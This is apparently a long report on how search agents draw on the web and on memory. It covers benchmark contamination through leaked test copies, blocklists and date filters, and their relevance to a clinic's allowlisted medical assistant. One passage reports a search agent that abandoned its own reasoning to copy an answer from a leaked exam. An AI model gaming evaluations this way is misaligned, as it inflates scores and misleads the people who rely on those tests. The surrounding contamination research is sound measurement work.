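If a portal reprints a whole forum post, $r = 1$, however much other text surrounds it. Light editing lowers the score only moderately. If a copier changes each word with probability 0.1, a five-word run stays intact with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. At 0.3, the probability falls to 0.17, and a full paraphrase may leave nothing to match. The method therefore works much better for syndicated articles and mirrors than for encyclopedia entries or machine-written summaries.

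To recognise copies of a blocked forum's posts, the clinic would also have to collect the posts first. Tang and colleagues could search for copies because they had already gathered the network's articles. They compared titles, accepting exact matches and those with a similarity of at least 0.8, but they caution that matching titles don't prove that the articles are identical. A match also doesn't show which text came first, so if a forum post quotes the CDC, the CDC's own page could look like a copy.

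With a vendor's search tool, the model reads the results before the clinic can check them for copies. To remove copies by matching before the model reads them, the clinic would have to run the search and fetch servers itself. Otherwise, it could use matching only in a later audit, and only if the vendor supplies readable text.

Tang and colleagues conclude that defenders against coordinated posting need information about accounts and platforms as well as content. In their study, a telling sign of coordination was several accounts promoting the same little-known brand within a day of each other. A platform can look for such patterns across all its users, but an operator who sees only a few pages per question would rarely notice them.

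## Experiments that block a site or allow only one

The clinic can't easily count how often unwanted text reaches its assistant, because nobody has marked every web page that makes a dubious claim about semaglutide. Researchers who test search agents can count leaks more easily, because they know the wording of every test question and its official answer and can look for both in an agent's records. They can also block a site, rerun the same questions and see whether the score falls.

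Such leaks are called search-time contamination. In November 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, named internet access as a common reason agents solve tasks with information they weren't meant to have.

### Blocking Hugging Face

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three of Perplexity's search agents: Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research. They chose Perplexity because it offered an allowlist, a blocklist and a date filter. In May and June 2025 they ran the agents on Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-written questions), SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions, which each agent answered four times).

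The leaks came from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA had restricted access to their own uploads, but other users had posted public copies. Some of those users had also removed the canary string, a marker that helps AI companies keep a test out of their training data.

Han and colleagues counted a question as contaminated if any URL the agent retrieved contained "huggingface" and the name of the test. That happened for about 3.4% of questions on Humanity's Last Exam, 1.0–1.2% on SimpleQA and 1.9–4.2% on GPQA, depending on the agent. In one log, Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer, found a different one in a copy of the exam, and gave the copied answer.

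On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Deep Research scored about 20 points higher on contaminated questions than on the rest, and Sonar Pro scored over 10 points higher. On GPQA, scores were no higher on contaminated questions. Either result could reflect a difference in difficulty between the contaminated questions and the others, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran the contaminated questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%, and Sonar Deep Research now showed an effect on GPQA too.

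The effect on a whole test is much smaller. If a share $\ell$ of questions leak, and accuracy on them is $a_1$ with the leak and $a_0$ without it, the total score rises by

$$\Delta = \ell\,(a_1 - a_0)$$

If the 15% means percentage points, this gives $0.034 \times 0.15 \approx 0.005$ for Humanity's Last Exam, or half a point. Han and colleagues argue that even small errors matter when companies compare models, since OpenAI's o3 beat o4-mini by only 2.2 points on that exam.

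Half a point is probably an underestimate, because the method missed copies on other sites and uploads to Hugging Face under other names. The method could also overcount slightly, since its search term for Humanity's Last Exam was "hle", which also appears in "athlete".

### Five search conditions

The researchers also ran all three tests under five conditions:

| Condition | What the agent could search | What it isolates | Result on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA |
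|---|---|---|---|
| Default | The whole web | The baseline | Highest scores |
| No search | Nothing, because the allowlist was empty | The contribution of search as a whole | Much lower |
| Site blocked | Everything except Hugging Face | The part that depends on Hugging Face | Slightly below default |
| Only that site | Hugging Face | How much Hugging Face can contribute alone | Well below the date cutoff |
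| Date cutoff | Pages dated before the test's release | The contribution of later pages | Below default, but well above no search |

GPQA scores hardly changed under any condition, which suggests that the agents could answer most of those questions without the web.

Blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of what search had added on the other two tests. Han and colleagues concluded that other sites, such as blogs, mirrors and research papers, also held useful material and perhaps leaked answers. Their experiment can't separate the effects of the two, because the agent could still read both legitimate help, such as a paper that explains the chemistry behind a question, and blog posts that reprint the question with its answer.

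Scores fell when a date cutoff removed pages from after the test's release. This is consistent with later copies and commentary having helped the agents, but the cutoff also removed legitimate new research. Perplexity told the researchers that the filter relies on the date recorded for each page, so undated pages could get past it. It is therefore uncertain how much later pages contributed to the scores.

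Allowing only Hugging Face is the condition closest to the clinic's allowlist. The researchers report how well the agents did with one permitted site, but not how many results came from other sites, so the experiment doesn't show how well the restriction kept those sites out.

They also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. They suspected that those companies' tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. The rarity of these links doesn't by itself show that the agents avoided leaks, since they could have found the questions on other sites.

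### Suspicious addresses and leaked answers

Wang and colleagues looked at the text of the pages as well as their addresses. They used six medical tests with 6,803 questions in total, and worked mainly with Tongyi Deep Research because it records every search and page visit. They looked for three kinds of leak:

- **Suspicious address.** The search results include an address associated with test material. The researchers compared addresses with a list of patterns covering Hugging Face datasets, GitHub, flashcard and homework sites, and the names of the tests.
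- **Leaked question.** The agent retrieves the wording of the question without the answer. The researchers took the longest stretch of text shared by the question and the retrieved content, and divided its length by that of the question.
- **Leaked answer.** The agent retrieves the exact question together with its official answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judged this, with instructions to reject questions that were merely similar.

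People then checked the model's judgements and confirmed about 95% of the leaked answers it reported on MedQA. On a sample from another test, Medbullets, the model found 83% of the leaks that people had identified.

The table compares accuracy on questions with and without a suspicious address, then gives the results for leaked answers.

| Test | Questions with a suspicious address | Accuracy without one | Accuracy with one | Questions with a leaked answer | Accuracy on those |
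|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 32% | 92.8% | 88.0% | 2.7% | 97% |
| MedMCQA | 74% | 90.2% | 86.1% | 24.3% | 95% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 30% | 94.2% | 95.7% | 7.7% | 98% |
| MedXpertQA | 41% | 37.6% | 45.0% | 0.9% | 74% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 questions | 48% | 20.8% | 29.2% | 2.0% | 100% |
| Medbullets | 32% | 74.4% | 80.0% | 3.0% | 89% |

Accuracy was higher on four tests and lower on two when a suspicious address appeared in the search results, so these addresses don't reliably predict a gain. The agent may never open the page, and the page may contain the questions without the answers. Some of the patterns used to flag addresses are also very broad, and match any address that contains "quiz" or "test". Harder questions may also distort the comparison, because an agent that searches for longer to answer them has more chances to encounter a suspicious address.

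Leaked answers had a much clearer effect. On MedQA, the agent's working answer was right 8% of the time just before it learned from a leaked answer and 90% of the time one turn later. Part of that increase comes from the scoring, which counted turns with no answer yet as wrong. Leaked questions gave no consistent benefit by themselves, but on four of the tests, an agent that had found a question's wording was 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely to find the answer on any later turn.

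Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. This figure seems to be the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions without a suspicious address. If so, the estimate relies on suspicious addresses, a measure that their own results show to be unreliable. Only three of the 149 questions had a leaked answer, so leaks could account for at most 2 points.

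### An index of selected sources

Wang and colleagues also gave the first 100 MedQA questions to three commercial agents. The agents don't provide their full search records, so the researchers checked the pages that each agent listed as visited. Gemini Deep Research had visited pages with both the question and its answer for 60 questions, Step Deep Research for 9, and Valyu Deep Research for none.

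Gemini's 60 leaks added little to its score, which was 99% with search and 97% without. An agent can read a leaked answer it would have given anyway, so leaks can far outnumber the marks gained from them.

The researchers think Step found fewer leaks because its search engine is oriented towards Chinese sites. Valyu appears to search selected sources, including PubMed, rather than the general web. That would exclude the revision sites and forums where people post exam questions, much as the clinic's allowlist would. Valyu had no leaks in 100 questions, but its true leak rate on MedQA could still be as high as about 3%.

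Wang and colleagues then tried Valyu on PubMedQA, a test with questions written from PubMed abstracts. This time Valyu leaked on most questions. The paper's main text gives the rate as 78%, but an appendix gives it as 65 out of 100 questions.

Valyu's selected sources prevented leaks only when they did not contain the test material. Similarly, the clinic's list would exclude a homework site with MedQA answers, but it includes PubMed, which contains the abstracts used to build PubMedQA.

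### How much of the gain comes from the leak

*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, examined five openly available agents on the web-browsing test BrowseComp. Its filters blocked Hugging Face datasets, GitHub repositories and any address containing the name of a test, and applied the same rules to search queries and results.

Depending on the agent, between 2.1% and 11.2% of runs had leaks. The filters lowered scores most for Agents-A1, which had the highest leak rate. Its accuracy on the affected questions fell from 91.6% to 46.5%, and its overall score fell from 63.4% to 58.3%. Apodex-mini had leaks in 3.3% of its runs but lost only 0.1 points overall, because it still answered most of the affected questions correctly.

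Agents-A1 scored higher than the researchers' own agent, which scored 61.6%, before filtering and lower afterwards. The researchers therefore had an interest in the result, though they have released their code and data so others can check it. They also restricted access to local files, so the site filter may not explain the whole drop.

Blocking has other weaknesses as evidence. Luo and Peng (2026) point out in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* that it also changes the rest of the search. An agent that can't open GitHub loses useful pages along with leaked answers. An extra source can also change what an agent does, even if the source's answer is wrong.

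To avoid these problems, they added a one-sentence claim to a document in a closed collection for each of 135 questions. One version of the claim gave the correct answer, and the other gave a wrong answer of the same type and similar length. Three open models scored 19 to 26 points higher with the correct version. The documents were otherwise the same, so the models must have been using the planted answer. The difference in scores includes both the help from a correct answer and the harm from a wrong one.

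Luo and Peng also split the answer between two documents, so that neither was enough alone. The two models they tested this way still scored 12 and 15 points higher with the correct version, but a detector that examined one document at a time could no longer identify the leaks. An auditor who checks pages separately could miss an answer that an agent pieces together from several. The experiment used small models and planted text, so it doesn't show how often this happens on the web.

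### The blocklists that test makers use

Some test makers block a single site. *MiroThinker* (2025), a paper on an open research agent, reports only that the team disabled access to Hugging Face.

Anthropic used a longer list when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, and published the list in the system card, the report that accompanies the model. The list has 27 patterns and covers both search and fetching. The software removes the slashes from the address and each pattern, puts both in lower case, and blocks the address if it contains the pattern.

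Such loose matching would be unsafe on an allowlist, but on a blocklist it mostly blocks too much. The pattern `last-exam` catches any page with those words in its address, including copies on unlisted sites. But `hf.co`, a short address for Hugging Face, also blocks every site whose name ends in `hf.com`. Anthropic avoided this problem for Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, by listing `://scale.com` and `.scale.com` separately, which covers the company's site and its subdomains without blocking `upscale.com`.

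The list also includes homework sites such as Course Hero, two research papers, and individual posts on X, Medium and Hacker News. Testers seem to have extended it whenever they found another leak, and it can't cover posts that appear later. Anthropic also had a model review the transcripts, and its staff marked confirmed leaks as wrong answers.

Developers couldn't reproduce this list with Anthropic's public fetch tool, because 15 of the patterns include a path and the tool's filter can't match such entries.

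Many of the entries on such blocklists are for copies. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on real AI research problems, has a separate blocklist for each of its five tasks. Together, the five lists include 57 addresses on arXiv, where researchers post papers, and 31 for mirrors and archives.

A stricter approach is to have a person check each page. *RMA* (2026), which describes an agent for research mathematics, reports that people reviewed every outside address before the agent could use its content. This is practical for a small set of maths problems, but the clinic couldn't do it while a patient waits for an answer.

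### From test questions to patients' questions

A leaked answer is a problem in a test because the testers want to know whether the agent can work out the answer without finding it online. Pang and colleagues accept that reading the same page may be fine in everyday use. A patient who asks about semaglutide and hair loss wants the assistant to find a page with the answer. The 24% of MedMCQA questions with leaked answers therefore doesn't show how often a restricted search would fail in the clinic's use.

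Other sites copy exam questions word for word, but a patient's question is usually worded in a new way. The claims a clinic wants to avoid may also appear in many wordings, so they are harder to find and count than test items. These rates could be higher or lower than the rate at which doubtful medical claims reach an answer.

The result also depends on the combination of agent, search engine and question. Leaks on the same 100 questions ranged from 0 to 60. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that this kind of contamination is a property of a particular run, not of the test, so the people who wrote a test can't certify that it is free of leaks. Likewise, the clinic can't rely on another organisation's audit of the same allowlist and would need to check its own assistant's records.

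### Date filters in forecasting tests

Forecasting researchers have thoroughly tested whether an operator can use a date filter to limit an assistant to what it could have found at a chosen moment, because their experiments depend on it. To avoid waiting for real events, they ask a model about events that have already happened and let it read only pages from before a cutoff. Any later fact that appears in those pages counts as a leak.

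In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) collected about 100 pages for each of 393 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. They searched Google with its `before:` filter, using the date each question opened as the cutoff, then repeated this with DuckDuckGo's date filter for 389 of the questions. A language model then rated how much each page revealed about the answer.

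| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any information from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly indicated the answer | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that stated the answer | 41% | 55% |

The model's ratings matched people's exactly for 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most of the disagreements were small.

Many leaks came from pages that their owners had updated. Google returned a database of missile tests, first published in 2017, that included launches up to 2023. Other pages showed new material around an old article. The page for a 2016 article revealed the answer to a question about North Korean missiles because its list of related articles mentioned a launch in December 2023. Some pages had the wrong date, including one supposedly last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page could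 also reveal an answer by not listing an event. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran up to 2025 listed no war, which answered the question of whether one would start before 2024.

A filter that judged every page's date correctly could still leak information about later events, because a search engine that has learned from those events can point a model towards the relevant old pages. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020. An article about the Electoral College ranked highly, although few people would have linked that date with US elections before the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

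To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. With only leak-free pages, the model scored 0.24, no better than it did without any pages. With only the pages that strongly indicated or stated the answer, it scored 0.11. The real effect is probably smaller, because a normal search would mix those few pages with dozens of harmless ones, and because the researchers used only questions for which at least one page stated the answer.

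*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, is more reassuring. It estimates that about 1.65% of the system's date-limited search results contained information from after the date limit. Removing everything that a detector flagged as later information changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because one rate is per search and the other is per question. If each search has an independent 1.65% chance of leaking, 15 searches have a 22% chance of at least one leak. El Lahib and colleagues also examined whole web pages, including sidebars, while the AIA team checked the search service's extracts and the passages its system cited.

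The low rate didn't hold for every model either. When the AIA team switched to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 17% of the news searches leaked, affecting 57% of the questions in one test. The model appeared to be the best forecaster the team had tried until they noticed the leaks. One search with a cutoff in July 2024 returned a company's share price from July 2025 because the page displayed a live price.

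Researchers now often add other checks to the date filter. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four layers: the date filter, a language model that checks the results for later information, date limits on other tools, and a blocklist of sites that publish the outcomes. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that in another forecasting test, 137 of 10,000 results that had passed a content filter (1.37%) still stated a later fact. Reviewers found no missed leaks among 1,000 of the other results, so the true rate is unlikely to be above about 1.7%.

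The clinic would face the same problem if a patient complained about an answer from last spring. Searching again with a date filter might return a drug label that the FDA has revised since then. To find out what the assistant had read, the clinic would need a copy of the label saved at the time.

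## What the model answers from memory

Even a filter that never failed would control only what the assistant retrieves. The underlying model was already trained on a vast amount of text, and the clinic did not choose which sites the text came from. If that text included the patient's forum post about halving her semaglutide dose, the model might repeat the claim without searching the web.

The model's memory, or parametric knowledge, can shape an answer even when the site filter works perfectly. This can happen when the model doesn't search, finds nothing useful, or finds a permitted page that contradicts what it learned.

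### When the model doesn't search

Anthropic lets Claude decide when to search, and Claude could easily treat a question about semaglutide's common side effects as stable knowledge that needs no search. The allowlist would then have nothing to filter. An operator can use the system prompt to make Claude search more readily, but the tool's `max_uses` setting only caps the number of searches.

Models differ greatly in how often they search. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 4,097 multiple-choice questions about public services in the US, Canada and Australia, and let each model decide whether to search. Gemini 3 Flash searched for 13.5% of the questions, while two Claude models and DeepSeek V3.2 searched for at least 99%. Most models searched much less for national questions than for local ones, presumably because they had memorized more about national government. For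 example, GPT-5.2 Chat searched for 19% of federal questions and 81% of municipal ones. A clinic that relies on well-known national agencies may therefore ask the kind of question for which models search least.

On average, skipped searches accounted for 34.5% of the wrong answers. In these cases the model answered correctly once the researchers gave it the right page. The models skipped searches selectively. Six of the seven that skipped often enough to judge were more accurate on the skipped questions than on the whole test with search disabled. GPT-5.4 still got nearly a third of its skipped questions wrong, though the scoring was strict, requiring exactly the right set of options out of eight.

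### Scores with search switched off

If a model can answer a question with search disabled, its correct answer under an allowlist may owe nothing to the permitted sites. In their study of leaked exam answers, Wang and colleagues ran Tongyi Deep Research both ways on six medical tests:

| Test | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, medical subjects | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% |
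| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 questions | 15.4% | 24.8% |

On 100 MedQA questions, search added only two points to Gemini Deep Research's score, which was 97% without it, and one point to Step Deep Research's. Tongyi Deep Research gained much more from search on MedMCQA, but that test also has the most leaked answers online. The older exams circulate so widely that many of their questions may be in the models' training data, so the models might do less well from memory on questions from real patients.

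The value of search also varied by test for the Perplexity agents that Han and colleagues studied. Their GPQA scores hardly changed without search, so those scores couldn't show whether an agent had access to the web. But with search, Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam and more than twice as high on SimpleQA.

### Questions about the last 90 days

One way to take memory out of the comparison is to ask about things that happened after training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), released in May, contains 335 such questions. It draws on events from six constantly updated databases, which cover news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes. It excludes events whose main facts people could have known more than 90 days earlier, widely reported events, and facts that might still change, such as box-office totals.

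Annotators then wrote questions that take several steps to solve, with at least one clue from the 90-day window. The answer can be older. One question leads from a vulnerability disclosed in 2026 to a similar flaw in another product and asks for the year of that flaw, which is 2020. Reviewers threw out a question if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes, or if older pages could replace all the recent ones.

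Without search, every model scored below 2%. On BrowseComp, the older test that this one imitates, the best model got 44.5% of questions right without search in at least one of four attempts. With search, the models did far worse on the new questions, as these averages over four attempts show:

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
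| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

The researchers describe the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points. Nine of the eleven models fell by 27 to 36 points, but the two DeepSeek models fell by only 23 and 14.

The new questions don't seem harder for people. Human testers using web search solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones. Leaked answers could explain part of the drop, because BrowseComp has been online longer. But in the *Glasseek* experiment, blocking leaks lowered even the worst-affected agent's score by only about 5 points. Memory is probably the larger cause, although the two experiments mostly used different agents.

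The age of a fact therefore affects how much the clinic's allowlist can do. The model may have learned semaglutide's long-established side effects from thousands of pages, including ones the clinic would never permit, and the allowlist can't remove that knowledge. If the FDA added a warning last month, the model is unlikely to have learned about it in training, so a correct answer about the warning almost has to come from a retrieved page, which will be on a permitted site if the filter works. But if the model doesn't search, it may still reproduce the old label from training, with no sign that the warning is missing.

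### When the search finds nothing useful

The sites on a narrow allowlist will sometimes not have the answer. Anthropic's search tool then returns an empty list, and the model can still answer from memory.

*LiveBrowseComp* tested a similar situation with a closed document collection for BrowseComp questions. It removed every document that supported the right answer and left the search tool running. Across six models, the average share of questions answered correctly in at least one of four attempts fell from 26.1% without search, when the models answered from memory, to 6.2% when they could search the remaining documents.

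Some of the remaining documents looked relevant but were misleading, and these may have led the models to give wrong answers to questions they could have answered correctly from memory. The score also counts a refusal as a failure, although the clinic would want a model to decline to answer when it finds no evidence. An empty list might produce different behaviour from a list of misleading pages, so the clinic can't tell from this result which kind of failure to expect.

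The same team found that more than half of search queries used information that had first appeared in the models' own reasoning, not in anything they had retrieved. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) reports that, on 366 questions, agents that retrieved the key evidence answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't. This suggests that agents rarely answered correctly from memory alone. But a model that already suspects the answer can search for it by name and find the evidence quickly, and its success would count towards the 73.8%. The analysis can't separate this advantage from skill at searching.

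If the assistant recalls from its training data a forum's claim that a lower dose stops hair loss, it might search PubMed for that claim and find a small study that supports it. The log would show a search, a permitted page and a citation, even though the idea came from the forum.

A model can also recall web addresses from memory. In the tests reported in *FrontierFinance* (2026), 26.7% of the pages that Claude Fable 5 tried to open were on domains that none of its earlier searches had returned; for most other models, the share was below 5%. An allowlist does help here, because the tool can block a remembered address like any other.

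### When a permitted page contradicts memory

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested what happens when a document contradicts what a model learned in training. He put a false one-sentence answer in front of each of 450 simple factual questions, such as who directed a film. The table shows how often three of the five models gave the false answer. The last two rows come from a smaller run of 100 questions.

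| Situation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model sees the document, then answers | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| The model answers first, then sees the document | 85% | 84% | 96% |
| The same, for the best-known subjects only | 72% | 71% | 95% |
| Told to use only the document | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Told to use its own knowledge | 8% | 6% | 12% |

When these models see a document before they answer, they nearly always follow it. They are less likely to follow it when they have already committed to an answer, especially about something well known. This could easily happen at the clinic if a patient asks about side effects, the assistant answers from memory, and a follow-up question leads it to a drug label that contradicts its answer. An agent might also commit to an answer earlier, while reasoning about what to search for, though the experiment didn't test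 that.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that the strongest predictor of a model resisting a document is whether the fact in question is disputed or changes over time. This predicted resistance better than the popularity of the subject, which was the main factor for Jeripity Venkata's more stable facts, such as who directed a film. Medical advice changes, so models may resist revised drug guidance more than his figures suggest.

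A model can retrieve the right document and still answer incorrectly. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that adding search tools to a model improved its answers to questions about medical guidelines only slightly, and sometimes made them worse. In one failure, the model found the correct guideline but also received other documents from a general web search, and the paper attributes the error to the conflict between them. An allowlist might have kept those documents out, but it wouldn't help if a permitted site carried both the old guideline and the new one.

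### Citations for answers the model already had

A model can write an answer from memory and then cite a page that happens to support it. The citation is correct, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation faithful only if the cited document influenced the statement.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how easily a model's citations can be shifted from one passage to another. They gave a model five passages and had it answer a question with a citation for each sentence. They then copied four words from one of the model's sentences into a passage it hadn't cited for that sentence, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman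 cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of the sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better. The test shows that a citation to the CDC is weak evidence that the CDC's page produced the answer. But all four models are small, with 7 billion parameters, and the test doesn't prove that the answers came from memory, because the model may have read the article about Ledger and then cited carelessly.

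### Requiring a search and restricting the answer

The clinic could require a search for every question. OpenAI's tool allows this, and the developer who reported the 13 leaks used that option. It would prevent skipped searches, but a model that searches can still answer badly. DeepSeek V3.2 searched for almost every question in the test by Liu and colleagues and got 51% right. In nearly half of its errors, it had retrieved the right page but still chose the wrong answer, although it answered correctly when given that page alone.

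Another remedy is to tell the model to use only its sources. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested this on six models with 125 questions and facts from Wikidata, a public database. He scored answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the correct answers. One prompt let the models add their own knowledge, and the other told them to use only the facts provided.

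| Facts in the prompt | Own knowledge allowed | Only the facts provided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.299 | 0.035 |
| Facts about something else | 0.231 | 0.005 |

The instruction suppressed nearly all the correct answers from memory. Canedo couldn't measure how much the instruction hurts performance when the facts are right, because the stricter prompt also required a different answer format, which affected the scores.

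This agrees with Jeripity Venkata's result that all five of his models followed a false document when told to use nothing else. A model that sets its memory aside loses one way to notice that a page is wrong, so the instruction could make text planted on a permitted site more effective. Both experiments also put short facts directly in the prompt, a single sentence in Jeripity Venkata's and about 50 brief statements in Canedo's. An assistant that has read 20 pages over ten turns may follow the instruction less reliably. The instruction also doesn't fix citations, since Khan and Bhuyan's prompt included it.

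### Refusing when the sources are silent

If the model may use only its sources and they contain no answer, it has to decline. Khan and Bhuyan told their models to reply "I don't know" when the passages were insufficient. All four models received the same passages, but the share of questions they declined ranged from 15% to 52%. In *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a test on documents that change over time, Claude scored near the bottom when it had no documents because it often said that it lacked the specific information. Once it could retrieve documents, it did better than any other model.

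Searching can make models refuse less often. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 889 questions that have no proper answer because they rest on a false premise, ask for something nobody knows or leave out necessary details. With search, the best model declined for the right reason 42.9% of the time. Nine of the ten did worse with search than without it, and search undid between 20% and 67% of the correct refusals, depending on the model.

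The researchers gave the models no instruction to refuse, so a clear instruction might improve these results. The questions also differ from the clinic's, which may have good answers on sites outside the allowlist. Still, the clinic shouldn't assume that its assistant will detect when the five sites don't contain an answer.

The clinic's software can automate some refusals by checking the log and replacing the answer with a fixed message if the model didn't search or every search returned an empty list. This check doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it misses cases where a search returns pages that don't contain the answer.

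### Checking each claim against its source

The clinic can also check whether each cited page supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes an earlier test in which the share of citations that passed such a check ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of financial research agents, the citations did not support 10–20% of the claims. One report said the UK's competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the cited page gave the date as 3 November.

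A person can catch an error like that in a minute, but checking every answer by hand would be slow, so the clinic would probably use a second model as the checker. That model can also draw on memory. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), fact-checking models judged claims better than chance without seeing any evidence. The checker might therefore approve a true statement about semaglutide even if the cited page doesn't contain it. The clinic can test for this by pairing true claims with pages that don't support them and counting how many the checker accepts.

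Even a perfect check wouldn't show whether the model had used the page. For many purposes that may not matter, because a patient who follows the link will find the claim on a site the clinic trusts. But the check covers only what the answer contains, so it can't detect a warning the model left out or a one-sided choice of studies that began with something the model remembered. It also assumes the cited page is correct. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark tests the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the supporting passage and the reliability of the source.

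A more radical remedy is to train a model to store very few facts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) anonymised the training text so that its models would learn language without learning many facts. Without documents, one 3-billion-parameter model scored 3.8% on a test of factual recall, compared with 40.3% for a version trained on ordinary text. When the models were given a passage to read, their confidence matched their accuracy more closely than it did in the ordinary versions. These models are far smaller than those in commercial search agents. It isn't clear whether a model trained this way would have enough medical knowledge to choose good searches and make sense of a drug label.

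## Whether a restricted search gives a replaceable body of knowledge

The clinic can't remove facts from a commercial model's memory, but it may be able to replace the material the model looks up. Lewis and colleagues did this in 2020 with the original RAG system, and their experiment is a good standard for judging a restricted web search.

### Replacing one Wikipedia with another

Lewis and colleagues built one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a December 2018 copy. They listed 82 world leaders who had changed between those dates and put each position into a template, such as "Who is the President of Peru?" The system answered every question once with each index, while the model's weights stayed the same. The last column in this table of the results is the remainder.

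| Active index | Named the 2016 leader | Named the 2018 leader | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% | 26% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% | 20% |

Replacing the index changed most of the answers, with no retraining. The researchers had trained the system with the 2018 index, but it did about equally well with the older one.

The system often failed to name either leader, which reflects its skill at finding and reading passages more than the effect of the swap. Among the answers that named one of them, 95% matched the index when the 2016 version was active, and 85% did when the 2018 version was active. Some of the outdated names may have come from the model's memory. But Wikipedia in 2018 still had articles about people who had left office, so the 12% of answers with outdated names doesn't measure memory alone. It represents only about ten of the 82 answers.

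### What the swap depended on

A swappable knowledge boundary is a known limit on what a system draws on, which an operator can change by replacing the collection and not the model. It has four requirements:

1. The operator can list the contents before anyone asks a question.
2. The contents stay the same between runs unless the operator changes them.
3. The operator can remove a document, and no later search returns it.
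4. Replacing the collection changes the answers.

Lewis and colleagues had all of these because their index held ordinary text that people could read and edit. An operator doesn't need to run a language model to check the list, its stability and the removal of documents. Whether the answers change also depends on the model, which may answer from memory even when the collection is good.

### A swap test

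A swap test measures the fourth requirement. Take $N$ questions whose answers differ between collections $A$ and $B$. For question $i$, let $a_i$ be the answer in $A$ and $b_i$ the answer in $B$, and let $y_i^A$ and $y_i^B$ be the system's answers when each collection is active. The share of answers that follow the active collection is

$$F = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{1}[y_i^A = a_i] + \mathbf{1}[y_i^B = b_i]\right)$$

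where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The share that match the inactive collection is

$$W = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{1}[y_i^A = b_i] + \mathbf{1}[y_i^B = a_i]\right)$$

For the Wikipedia experiment, $F$ is 69% and $W$ is 8%. Both numbers are needed because a model that ignored its sources and always gave the answer in $A$ from memory would have an $F$ of 50%, which might look like partial success, but its $W$ would also be 50%.

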